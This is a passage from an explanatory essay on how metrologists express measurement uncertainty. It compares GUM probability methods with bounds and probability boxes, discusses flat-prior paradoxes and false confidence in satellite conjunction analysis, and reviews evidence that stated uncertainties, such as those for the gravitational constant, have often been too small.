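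To shorten the chain, Eisenhart advised laboratories to leave out error in the national standard and to state that their results are in terms of, say, the volt as the Bureau maintains it. That error affects every laboratory in the country equally, so including it would make their results look less accurate relative to one another than they are. The approach does not work for comparing results from two countries.

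Bayesians have the best answer to the cancellation argument, which is that probability can include dependence between offsets. In the example of the twelve balances, suppose the laboratory thinks there is an even chance that one factory setting gave them all the same offset, and otherwise treats the offsets as independent. A shared offset would give the total a rectangular distribution between −12 and +12 mg. Allowing for both possibilities, the laboratory's 95 percent interval is ±10.8 mg, close to the worst case of ±12 mg. The figure of ±4 mg came from judging the offsets independent, which a laboratory should not do without grounds.

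This answer shows that using probability does not require assuming that unknown errors cancel. But the laboratory still has to choose the 50 percent probability of a common setting. If it chose 10 percent instead, the 95 percent interval would be roughly ±6 mg. Ferson would say that if nobody knows the number, the calculation should not require one, and that the honest result is the full range. But a laboratory that has to make a decision then needs the missing number again. If a buyer asks whether a result is reliable enough, "between 0 and 13 percent" may not answer the question. The buyer can act on the 13 percent, but that treats the worst case as the actual one.

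### Where people use these methods

Risk analysts and engineers use bounds most, because they often have to show from very little data that something is safe. They have applied probability boxes to groundwater, contaminated soil, asteroid impacts and the buckling of part of the Ariane 5 rocket. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published two reports that serve as manuals. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) explains how to build them from data or theory and how to merge conflicting sources. *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) shows how to calculate averages, variances and other statistics when each measurement is an interval. For example, if one measurement is between 0 and 2 and another is between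 1 and 3, their average is between 0.5 and 2.5, and their standard deviation can be anything from 0 to 2.1.

Some measurement standards also keep a separate term for systematic error. Pavese (2008), in *Analysis of consistency of the basic concepts for the expression of uncertainty*, notes that ISO 5725, a standard for testing laboratories, models a result as the sum of the general average, the laboratory's own bias and a random error, while the GUM has no bias term. The German standard DIN 1319 divides systematic error into a known and an unknown part. Testing laboratories can use a bias term because they often have a reference value from which to estimate it, but this does not help a laboratory whose offset nobody has measured.

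The GUM and its companion documents use ordinary probability distributions throughout rather than the alternatives, probably for several reasons. The 1980 postscript gives one of them, although it comes from the Bureau that had long recommended separate figures. Many users need a single number, and they rightly expect the person who made the measurement to work it out. Large tables of results also have no room for every detail. Change would also be expensive, which was one reason metrologists rejected even the 2014 draft of the GUM, which kept ordinary probability.

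There is also no single agreed alternative. A committee would have to choose between intervals, boxes, belief functions, random-fuzzy variables and Walley's probabilities, which use different rules for combining evidence. *Combining Interval and Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Berleant, Ferson and colleagues, 2005) still lists open problems in the algorithms, although work on intervals alone began in the 1960s.

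The two fields use the terms "Type A" and "Type B" differently. Ferson's slides list "Type A" as another name for variability and "Type B" as another name for ignorance. A metrologist who read the slides with the GUM's definitions in mind would apply intervals to the wrong components, such as a scatter of 0.6 mg taken from a handbook.

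## Whether a flat distribution can express ignorance

Supplement 1 treats the rectangular, or flat, distribution as the one that represents no knowledge beyond the bounds. A puzzle about a cube casts doubt on this. Suppose someone knows only that the cube's side is between 0 and 2 cm. A flat distribution for the side gives a probability of 1/2 that it is at most 1 cm. The volume is then between 0 and 8 cm³, and a flat distribution for the volume gives a probability of 1/8 that it is at most 1 cm³. But these are the same event, since a cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1 cm³.

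No distribution can be flat for both the side and the volume. A small step d*V* in volume corresponds to a step of d*V*/(3*s*²) in the side *s*. If the side has a constant density of 1/2, the density of the volume is therefore 1/(6*s*²), which is four times as high at 1 cm³ as at 8 cm³. So someone whose distribution for the side is flat has a definite opinion about the volume.

The puzzle matters little for the balance's offset, because everyone states offsets in milligrams and has no use for their cubes. It matters more for the scatter. Berger (2025), in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, recalls that nineteenth-century analysts described scatter by *σ*, *σ*², 1/*σ*² or log *σ*. A flat prior on any of these gives a t-distribution for the average, but the degrees of freedom depend on which one is chosen. The table gives the results for the balance when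 each set of readings has a standard deviation of 0.6 mg.

| Flat prior on | Degrees of freedom, ten readings | Standard uncertainty of the average, ten readings | Three readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*σ*² | 11 | 0.19 mg | 0.35 mg |
| log *σ* | 9 | 0.22 mg | does not exist |
| *σ* | 8 | 0.23 mg | does not exist |
| *σ*² | 7 | 0.25 mg | does not exist |

Supplement 1 uses a prior that is flat in log *σ*. The GUM's formula, *s*/√*n*, gives the same standard uncertainty as a flat prior on 1/*σ*². So in Bayesian terms, the dispute over small samples that caused the 2014 draft to fail was partly about which function of *σ* should have a flat prior to express ignorance.

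### Replies to the cube

Jaynes replied that a problem's wording often contains more information than it seems to. If it includes no unit of length, someone who works in inches knows as much as someone who works in centimetres, and both should use the same prior. The only density for a positive size that keeps its form when the unit changes is proportional to 1/size, which is flat on a logarithmic scale. This removes the conflict, because the logarithm of the volume is three times the logarithm of the side. If the side is between 0.5 and 2 cm, the probability that it is at most 1 cm is 1/2 whichever quantity the person starts from.

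But the puzzle allows sides down to zero, which makes the area under 1/size infinite, so Jaynes's density gives no answer. In 1973 Jaynes admitted that he could not see how to apply the method unambiguously to some problems, such as an old one about a mixture of wine and water.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a more general rule, which makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values. Mana and Palmisano (2015), in *Covariant priors and model uncertainty*, recommend this rule to metrologists. They treat the side or the volume as a label for the possible distributions of the data and spread the prior evenly over those distributions, so the result is the same whichever label is used.

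For the cube, however, Jeffreys's answer depends on the instrument. If the person will use a calliper with the same standard deviation at every size, the prior is flat in the side and the probability is 1/2. If they will measure the water the cube displaces, again with a constant standard deviation, the prior is flat in the volume and the probability is 1/8. The rule is consistent only because the prior describes the planned measurement rather than what anyone knows about the cube.

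Jeffreys's rule can also give a wrong answer when there are many unknowns. Suppose a laboratory estimates its balance's scatter by weighing thousands of different objects twice each. Berger notes that the posterior for the variance then converges to half the true value. The laboratory would get a standard deviation of 0.42 mg instead of 0.6 mg, and weighing more objects would make it more certain of the wrong figure.

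José Bernardo and Berger developed reference priors partly to avoid such failures. A reference prior is chosen so that the data can add as much as possible about a single named quantity. Berger says that an objective prior should depend on which quantity is of interest. *Reference Analysis* calls the results objective only in the sense that they depend on the assumed model and the observed data alone. That is useful in a standard method, but making the prior depend on the quantity of interest gives up the idea that it expresses a state of knowledge, because a laboratory's knowledge does not change when a customer asks about the volume as well as the side.

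Subjectivists such as D'Agostini never accepted that idea. They treat a flat distribution as an opinion like any other, so a person may assign a probability of either 1/2 or 1/8, but not both. They concede that information alone does not determine the probability. Someone who refuses to choose could state a lower probability of 1/8 and an upper probability of 1/2.

### The sum of a hundred squares

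In 1959 the statistician Charles Stein described a problem in which flat priors fail badly. Suppose a laboratory measures a hundred quantities once each, with noise of known standard deviation 1, and the true value of each quantity is 1. The squares of the true values add up to 100. Each reading is the true value plus noise, so its square averages 1 + 1 = 2, and the squares of the readings add up to about 200.

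With a flat prior, the laboratory's belief about each quantity is a normal distribution centred on the reading *x*, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected square is *x*² + 1. The extra 1 adds another 100 over the hundred quantities, so the laboratory expects a total near 300. The variance of each square is 2 + 4*x*², which sums to 200 + 4 × 200, or 1,000, so the standard deviation of the total is about 32. The true total of 100 is more than six standard deviations below the expected total.

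The noise has raised the total twice, first by inflating the squares of the readings and then through the laboratory's uncertainty about each true value. For a single quantity, the expected square is too high by 2 on average, but this is hard to notice because the expected square has a standard deviation of about 3. With a hundred quantities, the average excess grows to 200, while the standard deviation grows only to about 30.

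Flat priors on a hundred separate quantities strongly favour large values for the sum of their squares. Nearly all the volume of a hundred-dimensional space lies far from the centre, so the prior density of the sum is proportional to its 49th power. Before any reading, a sum near 300 is about 2 × 10²³ times as credible as one near 100.

Supplement 1 gives the same 300 ± 32, because it assigns each input the same normal distribution and propagates these distributions through the model. In *Some Thoughts About the Frequentist and the Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty*, Attivissimo, Giaquinto and Savino consider a voltmeter that reads 2.5 mV, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 mV and a voltage known to be between −10 and +10 mV. To estimate the square of the voltage, a frequentist subtracts the noise variance from the squared reading and gets 5.25 mV², while the Bayesian method adds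 it and gets 7.25 mV². This is the same disagreement as between 99 and 101 mm² for the area of a square.

They then simulated both methods. Subtracting gave the smaller average squared error when the true voltage was well inside the range, but the full Bayesian calculation did better when voltages were spread evenly over the whole range, with an average squared error of 102 against 137. Its advantage came from voltages near ±10 mV, where the prior's sharp edges keep the estimate within the range. So the Bayesian answer is better only if the edges are exactly where the laboratory puts them and voltages near them are as common as the rest. Attivissimo and colleagues conclude that knowing a quantity lies within an interval is very different from knowing that it is uniformly distributed there.

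In *About the Frequentist and the Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty*, Giaquinto, Fabbiano and colleagues (2014) argue more broadly that a prior chosen for its neutrality about one quantity cannot simply be propagated to another, which is how Supplement 1 proceeds. Their example is a welding machine that made 3 defective welds in 100. A flat prior gives a defect rate of 3.9 percent, Jeffreys's rule gives 3.5 percent, and a third prior gives the 3 percent that most people would expect. But for the chance that two welds in a row are defective, even the third prior gives 1.19 per thousand (they print 1.53, apparently a slip), while the unbiased frequentist estimate is 0.61 per thousand.

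A prior that links the hundred quantities resolves the problem in Stein's case. Mana and Palmisano treat the quantities as draws from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are both unknown. The readings average about 1 and have a variance of about 1. Noise alone would produce that much variance, which is evidence that the true values barely differ. The posterior therefore pulls each estimate towards the common average, and the expected sum of squares falls to about 114, with a standard deviation of about 22, which puts the true value well within range.

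The flat priors excluded this evidence because they made the quantities independent, so learning 99 of the true values exactly would provide no information about the hundredth. That is a strong assumption for a laboratory to make when it means to express ignorance, and it resembles the assumption of independent offsets that Ferson criticised.

A reference prior for the sum of squares also puts the total near 100, but it shrinks every estimate to about half its reading, so the estimates average about 0.5 although the readings average 1. The linking prior gives sensible estimates of both the total and the average because it adds a plausible assumption about how the quantities are related. That assumption would be harder to defend for a hundred unrelated quantities, such as a voltage, a length and a temperature.

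### A proof against information as probability

In *Paradox?*, Willink (2024) restates a proof from a 2022 paper on revising the GUM. The proof is meant to refute the premise that any set of information about a quantity corresponds to exactly one probability distribution. Willink finds this premise in Supplement 1's statement that a distribution expresses a state of knowledge.

Suppose two separate sets of information about a quantity *X* correspond to the densities *f*₁ and *f*₂. Willink combines them by multiplying the densities and rescaling. Let *Y* be a nonlinear function of *X*. Changing from *X* to *Y* multiplies a density by a factor |d*x*/d*y*|. This factor appears once if a laboratory combines the densities before changing variable, but twice if it changes variable first, because each density then carries the factor. The results differ, so Willink concludes that the premise must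 be false.

Suppose two independent sources each report only that the cube's side is between 1 and 2 cm. Multiplying the two flat densities for the side gives another flat density, so the probability that the side is at most 1.5 cm is 1/2. Converting both densities to volume before multiplying them gives a probability of 2/3 for the same event.

The algebra is correct, but the multiplication rule is not generally valid. By Bayes' theorem, each density is a likelihood multiplied by the person's prior, so multiplying the two densities counts that prior twice. The correct rule divides the product by the prior. The prior, like each density, gains a factor |d*x*/d*y*| when the variable changes, so the division removes the extra factor and both routes agree. In the cube example, both give 1/2 for someone who started with a flat prior for the side.

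Willink's rule works without the division only if the starting prior is flat, and the prior cannot be flat for both the side and the volume. The proof is therefore a version of the cube puzzle. It applies to anyone who thinks that information fixes a distribution without a starting prior, or that ignorance means a flat distribution on every scale. It also applies wherever Supplement 1 assigns a rectangular distribution from bounds alone, because the result depends on whether the laboratory states the bounds for the side or the volume. It does not apply to a Bayesian who names a starting prior and keeps to it, or to one who uses Jeffreys's rule with a stated measurement.

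Willink says the proof does not apply to subjective belief but does apply to the rest of objective Bayesian statistics. He wants metrologists to stop assigning distributions to constants, which is a stronger conclusion than the proof supports. Hening Huang, who calls the result a paradox, accepts both answers as theoretically correct and proposes using a measure of entropy to choose between them. Such a measure is unnecessary if one of the answers counts the prior twice.

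Willink's 2022 paper also argues that subjective priors can give a client unacceptable results when an analyst mixes personal doubt with the unpredictability of a physical process. Such a case is easy to construct. A technician believes that a certain maker's 100 g weights are correct to within a standard deviation of 0.1 mg. A client sends in one that is 1 mg too heavy, and ten readings on a balance with no offset average exactly 1 mg too high, with a standard uncertainty of 0.19 mg. Combining the belief with the readings gives an excess of 0.22 ± 0.09 mg. The client wanted to know whether this weight was unusual, but the certificate mostly reflects the technician's expectation that it was not.

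A more cautious prior would give some probability to the weight being badly made, and the readings would then largely determine the result. The example is an argument against confident priors about a client's own object, but a weaker one against a prior for the offset, which the readings cannot determine.

### Satellites and false confidence

When two satellites are about to pass close together, an operator has to decide whether to move one. The tracking data give an estimated miss distance and a standard deviation for the error in each direction. The usual method puts a normal distribution around the estimated position and calculates the probability that falls inside a circle whose radius is the combined size of the satellites.

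Suppose the combined radius is 5 m and the estimated miss distance is 25 m. If the standard deviation is 17.5 m, the collision probability is 1.5 percent. If poorer data raise the standard deviation to 100 m, the probability falls to 0.12 percent, and at 800 m it is 0.002 percent. Engineers call this probability dilution. It happens here because the distribution spreads over a larger area, so less of it falls within the 5 m circle.

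Taken at face value, it means that worse tracking makes satellites safer. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, compare this with a case in which more variation does make a collision less likely. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide, and one has a faulty thruster that pushes it by a random amount in a random direction. The stronger and more variable the push, the better the chance of a miss. That variation is aleatory and changes the orbit, whereas poor tracking changes only the operator's estimate of it.

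If the standard deviation is ten times the combined radius, the calculated probability that the satellites will miss is at least 99.5 percent whatever the data are, even when they are going to collide. Operators know about dilution and act on collision probabilities much smaller than 0.5 percent. Balch and colleagues tested the threshold of 0.044 percent, above which a NASA team treated an encounter as high risk. When satellites are heading straight at each other, operators using this threshold would be warned 91 percent of the time if the standard deviation is ten times the combined radius, and 65 percent of the time if it is twenty times. They would never be warned if the standard deviation is more than about 34 times the combined radius, which is 170 m for a combined radius of 5 m.

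They trace this to a general theorem. If a method describes a fixed unknown by a probability density, then for any degree of belief and any frequency below 100 percent, however high, there is a false statement to which the method gives at least that much belief at least that often. To prove it, they draw a very small region around the true value. A bounded density puts little probability inside the region, so nearly all the probability goes to the false statement that the value lies outside.

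In the balance example, suppose the object's true mass is 2 mg above 100 g. The laboratory's density for the mass never exceeds about 0.5 per mg, so it gives a probability of at least 99.9 percent to the false statement that the mass is not within 0.001 mg of that value. This should not trouble anyone, because only a person who already knew the mass could have picked that statement, and the laboratory would be right to doubt any other interval of that width just as strongly. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) concedes that the existence of such statements may not be a serious concern by itself. Satellites are different because the small region is the one that matters, and everybody can name it in advance.

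Later work has narrowed down which problems produce false confidence. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found the more extreme cases in nonlinear functions of several unknowns. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concludes that the afflicted hypotheses are, roughly, those stating that a value lies outside some convex region, such as a circle. Both descriptions fit the satellite case, where the miss distance is the square root of a sum of two squares. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) treats that case as Stein's problem with two quantities instead of a hundred, with noise causing the error that the number of quantities causes in the original. Simply subtracting an offset, as with the balance, is much safer.

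Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position, sized to contain the true position at a known rate, and moving a satellite whenever the regions overlap. With regions of four standard deviations, collisions would occur in at most 0.23 percent of encounters. But if each position has a standard deviation of 100 m in every direction, the operator would have to act or wait for better data whenever a predicted pass is closer than about 800 m, although nearly all of those passes would be harmless.

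In their published reply, *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) agree about the flat prior but propose a different solution. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. They simulated satellites on course for a barely glancing collision. As the noise grew, the Bayesian probability of a miss kept rising, while the confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95 percent confidence in only 5 percent of the data sets. In one example, with a combined radius of 2, an observed distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the confidence in a collision is 22 percent, compared with a probability of about 5 percent under the flat prior.

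These figures are not degrees of belief, though. With an estimated distance of 25 m, a combined radius of 5 m and a standard deviation of 800 m, the same formula gives a confidence of 99.95 percent in a collision. No operator should be that sure of a collision, because the figure means that the data are far too poor to rule one out.

Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, also prefer frequentist methods. In their simulation, two objects with a combined radius of 10 m are heading straight for each other, and the standard deviation is 100 m. In 2 percent of cases, the calculated collision probability falls below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for ignoring an encounter. An operator who took the threshold as the chance of missing a real collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

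A Bayesian can answer that the 2 percent is how often a collision would look safe, while the threshold concerns how often an encounter that looks safe ends in a collision. Nothing directs objects in unrelated orbits toward each other, so a flat prior for their relative position near the point of closest approach may be close to the real frequencies. If so, about 1 in 200 encounters with a calculated probability of 0.5 percent will end in a collision. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian--frequentist via media* (2023) accepts that false confidence disappears when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model.

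Carpenter and colleagues point out that the standard calculation is a Bayesian posterior only if the prior is flat, and they outline how to estimate a better prior from records of past encounters. Choosing a prior then becomes a question about orbital traffic rather than about how to express ignorance. Even with a good prior, an operator should not treat a low probability based on poor data like one based on good data. Better tracking could still change the probability based on poor data a great deal, and it may cost less than a manoeuvre.

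### Changing the prior on purpose

Since no rule produces a prior that everyone must accept, an analyst can try several reasonable ones and see whether the conclusion holds. Berger shows why this matters with an experiment in which people tried to influence a random device by thought. Out of 104,490,000 trials that should have split evenly, 52,263,470 went the intended way. An excess this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. Yet a Bayesian who gives "no influence" an initial probability of 1/2, and otherwise spreads belief evenly over all success rates from 0 to 1, ends up 92 percent sure that there was no influence.

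The flat prior causes this by taking seriously the idea that thought could shift the success rate to 10 or 90 percent, which the data rule out. Berger suggests limiting the shift to some maximum and varying it. If the largest conceivable shift is 1 percentage point, the probability of no influence falls to 19 percent, and if it is 0.1 of a point, to 2 percent. The data do not settle the question without a judgement about how large an effect could be. (The initial 1/2 is also generous to psychokinesis.)

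In the balance example, the combined standard uncertainty ranges only from 0.61 to 0.63 mg across the table's four priors for the scatter. The prior for the offset matters more, but whether it affects a decision depends on what the customer wants to know. Suppose the customer will reject the object if its mass is more than 4 mg above 100 g. The measured mass was 2.4 mg above 100 g. Even if the offset is −1 mg, the worst value within the maker's bounds, the probability that the object is too heavy is below 0.1 percent, so every prior within those bounds leads to the same decision.

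If the limit is 3 mg, the probability that the object is too heavy is 20 percent with a rectangular distribution for the offset, 10 percent with a triangular one and 6 percent with a normal one that places the bounds at three standard deviations. A customer who tolerates a risk of 15 percent would reject the object under the rectangular distribution and accept it under the other two. The laboratory should then say that the answer depends on the distribution assumed for the offset, and offer a calibration.

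Someone still has to decide which priors are reasonable. If the laboratory also allows a prior that puts the offset at either bound with equal probability, the figure rises to 49 percent. Reporting the whole range is close to Walley's lower and upper probabilities, although a Bayesian may see the range as a check on one distribution rather than a replacement for it.

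## How stated uncertainties compared with later measurements

A laboratory can carefully choose a prior for its balance's offset and still be badly wrong about that offset. The JCGM wants stated uncertainties to be realistic, and comparing past results with later measurements shows how often they have been.

Researchers can check a result by dividing its difference from a later, better value by the combined standard uncertainty. The balance gave 2.4 mg above 100 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.61 mg. If a much better laboratory then found 4.9 mg, the first result would be off by 4.1 standard uncertainties. With normal errors and correct uncertainties, a ratio above 2 should occur about 5 percent of the time. One large ratio therefore proves little, but a high share of large ratios means the uncertainties are too small. If no better value exists, researchers can compare two results of equal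 standing by dividing their difference by the square root of the sum of their squared uncertainties.

Results that share an error, such as one factory's miscalibration of all its balances, can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) describes six measurements of a parameter in particle physics that agreed reasonably well before 1973. More accurate measurements have since differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found the reason in the experiments. Stated uncertainties therefore probably fail at least as often as results disagree.

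### Constants that moved outside their limits

In *Enduring Values* (1972), W. J. Youden, a statistical consultant at the US National Bureau of Standards, collected 15 values of the astronomical unit, the average distance from the Earth to the sun, dating from 1895 to 1961. According to Stigler's *Statistics and the Question of Standards* (1996), each value after the first fell outside the range stated for the one before it. Even if each range covered only one standard uncertainty either way, and each new value was no more precise than the last, 14 misses in a row would occur in fewer than one in a thousand series.

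Youden also plotted 24 measurements of the speed of light. Cherry points out in *Measurement Error* that they spread over 3.5 km/s, although half of the claimed errors were well under 0.5 km/s. In a third case, similar to that of the balance, physicists in Ottawa measured the acceleration due to gravity by timing the fall of a rule in an evacuated tube. They dropped each of two equally well calibrated rules 32 times, and the averages were 980.6139 and 980.6124 cm/s². The difference is nearly eight standard deviations, judged by the scatter alone, so each rule presumably had its own fixed error.

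In his earlier article *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961), Youden complained that laboratories often calculated their errors from a series of their own observations. He thought such figures were no more relevant to a result's actual error than "the neatness of the laboratory". His complaint supports the GUM's requirement that laboratories add a figure for the offset. But in *Enduring Values* he found that results also disagreed by much more than the investigators' "paper" estimates of systematic error suggested. Those estimates were judgements, like the GUM's Type B evaluations.

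Youden blamed the way laboratories work. Each laboratory changes almost nothing in its own setup, but everything differs from one laboratory to the next, so nobody can tell which part of the apparatus caused a difference. Cherry describes a better plan for the Ottawa experiment, with two rules, two clocks and two air pressures. The plan makes 16 drops with each of four combinations, chosen so that each rule is used with both clocks and both pressures. It would still take 64 drops, and would measure the effects of all three.

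### Forty-one thousand measurements

Youden chose his examples to make a point. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) uses a much larger dataset of 41,000 measurements covering 3,200 quantities, with at least five measurements of each quantity. Bailey compared every pair of results for the same quantity. The table shows how often pairs differed by more than 2 or 5 combined standard uncertainties, and how many combined standard uncertainties would be needed to cover 95 percent of the pairs.

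| Measurements | More than 2 | More than 5 | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Key comparisons of measurement standards | 23% | 6% | 5.7 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 8% | 7.2 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2% | 3.5 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2% | 3.7 |
| Normal errors, correctly stated | 5% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |

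The first row includes the key comparisons, in which national laboratories test their standards against one another. Counting pairs makes the record look worse than counting individual results would. If one laboratory in ten is far off and the other nine agree, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20 percent. Even so, large errors are clearly much more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

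Most stated uncertainties in physics and medicine were about the right size, but large disagreements between measurements were more common than a normal distribution predicts. When the differences are divided by their stated uncertainties, the tails of the resulting distribution fit a t-distribution with only two or three degrees of freedom. Understating every uncertainty by the same factor would have produced a wider normal distribution instead. Bailey suggests that researchers find most large hidden errors by varying the conditions and checking whether the result changes, and that a few errors survive. On this model, more independent checks give lighter tails, and the observed tails imply that researchers usually make very few such checks.

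A t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which Supplement 1 gives for three readings, has no finite standard deviation. If real errors follow such a distribution, the GUM has no sound basis for adding their variances, however probability is interpreted. With one degree of freedom, the widths of independent errors add directly. Colclough wanted bounds to be added this way too, but for a different reason.

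Some laboratories do much better for physical standards such as mass and length, where results from six leading national laboratories fit a t-distribution with about ten degrees of freedom. In chemical analysis, results from the same six laboratories fit one with about two, so skill alone does not explain the difference. Bailey attributes the lighter tails for physical standards to shared methods and regular comparisons, which are more certain to improve agreement than accuracy.

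### Dark uncertainty

In *Dark uncertainty* (2011), Thompson and Ellison tested the GUM's procedure more directly by comparing standard uncertainties that chemists had calculated with it to reproducibility standard deviations, which describe how much results vary when different laboratories apply the same method. The GUM figures were generally substantially smaller. According to Bailey, in 6 of the 28 key comparisons they studied, results scattered more than five times as widely as the stated uncertainties implied.

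They called the missing part "dark uncertainty", because it shows up only when someone compares results. Suppose ten laboratories weigh the same object, each states a standard uncertainty of 0.61 mg, and their results have a standard deviation of 1.0 mg. The dark uncertainty is then √(1.0² − 0.61²), or 0.79 mg.

The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) gives two likely causes. Chemists easily overlook important contributions to the uncertainty, so their measurement models are incomplete, and they may unconsciously favour information that makes it look small.

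### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant *G* sets the strength of the attraction between masses. According to Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*, physicists know the corresponding constant for electromagnetism with about 100,000 times less uncertainty. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) lists 16 results for *G*, ranging from 6.67191 to 6.67559 in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². In the same units, their standard deviation is 0.00109, about four times the median stated uncertainty of 0.00026.

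A 2010 measurement of the gravitational constant by the US institute JILA, 6.67260 ± 0.00025, and a 2014 measurement by the BIPM, 6.67554 ± 0.00016 (both in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), differ by ten combined standard uncertainties. The two most precise results so far, which a single Chinese team published in 2018 using two different methods, differ by 2.7 combined standard uncertainties.

Several of the 16 results have changed since publication. A Chinese result from 1999 was originally 6.6699 ± 0.0007. It rose to 6.6723, a shift of more than three times the original uncertainty, after the team allowed for the gravity of the air that the large masses displaced and for uneven density within the masses. The JILA group found that it had miscalculated two effects and nearly doubled its stated uncertainty when it corrected them. The BIPM team had applied one correction twice.

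The BIPM's results from 2001 and 2014 agree closely, and both lie well above the other 14 results. The second balance was a rebuild of the first, so the agreement may reflect a shared error. To check this, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought the BIPM's balance to Maryland in 2016 and repeated the experiment. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first replication of a high-precision measurement of *G*.

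Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, worried about unconsciously steering the result towards the French value. According to NIST, a colleague therefore subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024 and spent two more years on the analysis, which was no longer protected from bias because he knew the number.

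The result, published in April 2026, is 6.67387, which is 0.0235 percent below the French result. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the new result's standard uncertainty as 0.00038. The two results differ by about four times their combined standard uncertainty, although both experiments used the same balance.

The NIST team measured *G* in four ways, using either copper or sapphire masses and either letting the balance twist freely or holding it still with a voltage. In *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, Kumar (2026) reproduces the copper and sapphire values measured with the balance held still. They differ by 150 parts per million, more than three times their combined uncertainty, although NIST announced that the two materials gave virtually identical results. The final uncertainty of 57 parts per million is larger than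 three of the four individual uncertainties, presumably because it allows for this disagreement.

Kumar thinks part of the disagreement may come from a fixed offset between the methods. The free method gives a larger torque than the voltage method, by about 1.9 piconewton-metres for both materials. A fixed difference is a larger fraction of a smaller torque, so it amounts to 61 parts per million for copper and 137 for sapphire, close to the observed gaps of 57 and 150. An error proportional to the torque fits much worse. The data do not show which method is off or why, and Kumar assumes that the errors in the differences are independent. The team could see the pattern only because it had changed the masses and the method within one laboratory, as Youden had recommended.

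### Why the stated figures were too small

Most published explanations concern plain mistakes or effects nobody had listed. Bailey adds a German measurement of *G* that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted value. It took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a wrong assumption about an electrical device. At NIST, a ring that positioned radioactive samples had slipped over 35 years and spoiled several half-life measurements. Errors that people had listed but underestimated seem rarer. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the electron's charge may be an example, because it relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. According to Henrion and Fischhoff, it was off by three standard deviations.

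These explanations are a skewed sample, because researchers can find and publish a missing correction, but there is no specific mistake to find when an expert set a bound at 1 mg and 3 mg would have been wiser. Either cause could explain the general shortfall that Thompson and Ellison found in chemistry.

If people underestimate the errors they list, that counts against Type B evaluations and any calculation that uses them. It does not count against probability in particular, because the same experts would supply the bounds for Colclough's method or a probability box. It does count against the rectangular distribution, which assigns zero probability to an offset beyond the bounds. A t-distribution would allow for such an offset, as would a belief function that puts some weight on a wider range.

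No rule for combining errors can include one that nobody has thought of. Adding components directly instead of adding their variances gives some accidental protection, since it doubles the total when there are four equal components. But for the comparisons between laboratories in Bailey's table, uncertainties would have to be more than four times as large to cover 95 percent of the pairs. When Bailey added the two laboratories' uncertainties directly within each pair, the ratios shrank by about a quarter, and the tails kept their shape.

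Adjustment towards earlier results makes stated uncertainties look more reliable than they are. Researchers look hard for a mistake when a result surprises them, but may stop looking when they get the one they expected. Bailey found that physics results agree better when they are published close together in time, but did not find this in medicine. Shared methods could also explain the pattern in physics. Laboratories can use sealed envelopes to guard against such adjustment, whichever theory of probability they prefer.

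These studies show that many stated uncertainties were too small, but not how much of the problem was due to degrees of belief. They don't show whether judged components did worse than calculated ones, because Bailey merged the two wherever a paper gave both, and Thompson and Ellison compared totals.

Bailey's data are also useful to both frequentists and Bayesians. A frequentist who treats an offset as a draw from a population of errors often has to imagine that population, but Bailey's data describe a real one, at least for whole results. In such comparisons, 12 percent of pairs differ by more than five standard uncertainties, which gives a Bayesian a good reason not to use a normal distribution. Bailey recommends t-distributions as priors.

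### Enlarged uncertainties and random effects

When results disagree, someone who needs one value can multiply all the uncertainties by a common factor. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the physical constants, does this for *G*. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) reports its 2022 adjustment, which uses 16 measurements and a factor of 3.9. This is the smallest factor that puts every result within twice its enlarged uncertainty of the average. The data had not changed since 2018, so the recommended value is still 6.67430 ± 0.00015.

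The physicist Raymond Birge proposed a different way to choose the factor. His method divides each result's distance from the weighted average by its uncertainty, adds up the squares, divides the sum by one less than the number of results, and takes the square root. For *G* the squares add up to 198, so the factor is √(198/15), or 3.6. Merkatas and colleagues think CODATA's rule is too strict, because among 16 results with correct uncertainties, there is a 53 percent chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations off. They also find that the data determine the factor poorly, with a 95 percent interval from 2.2 to 4.6.

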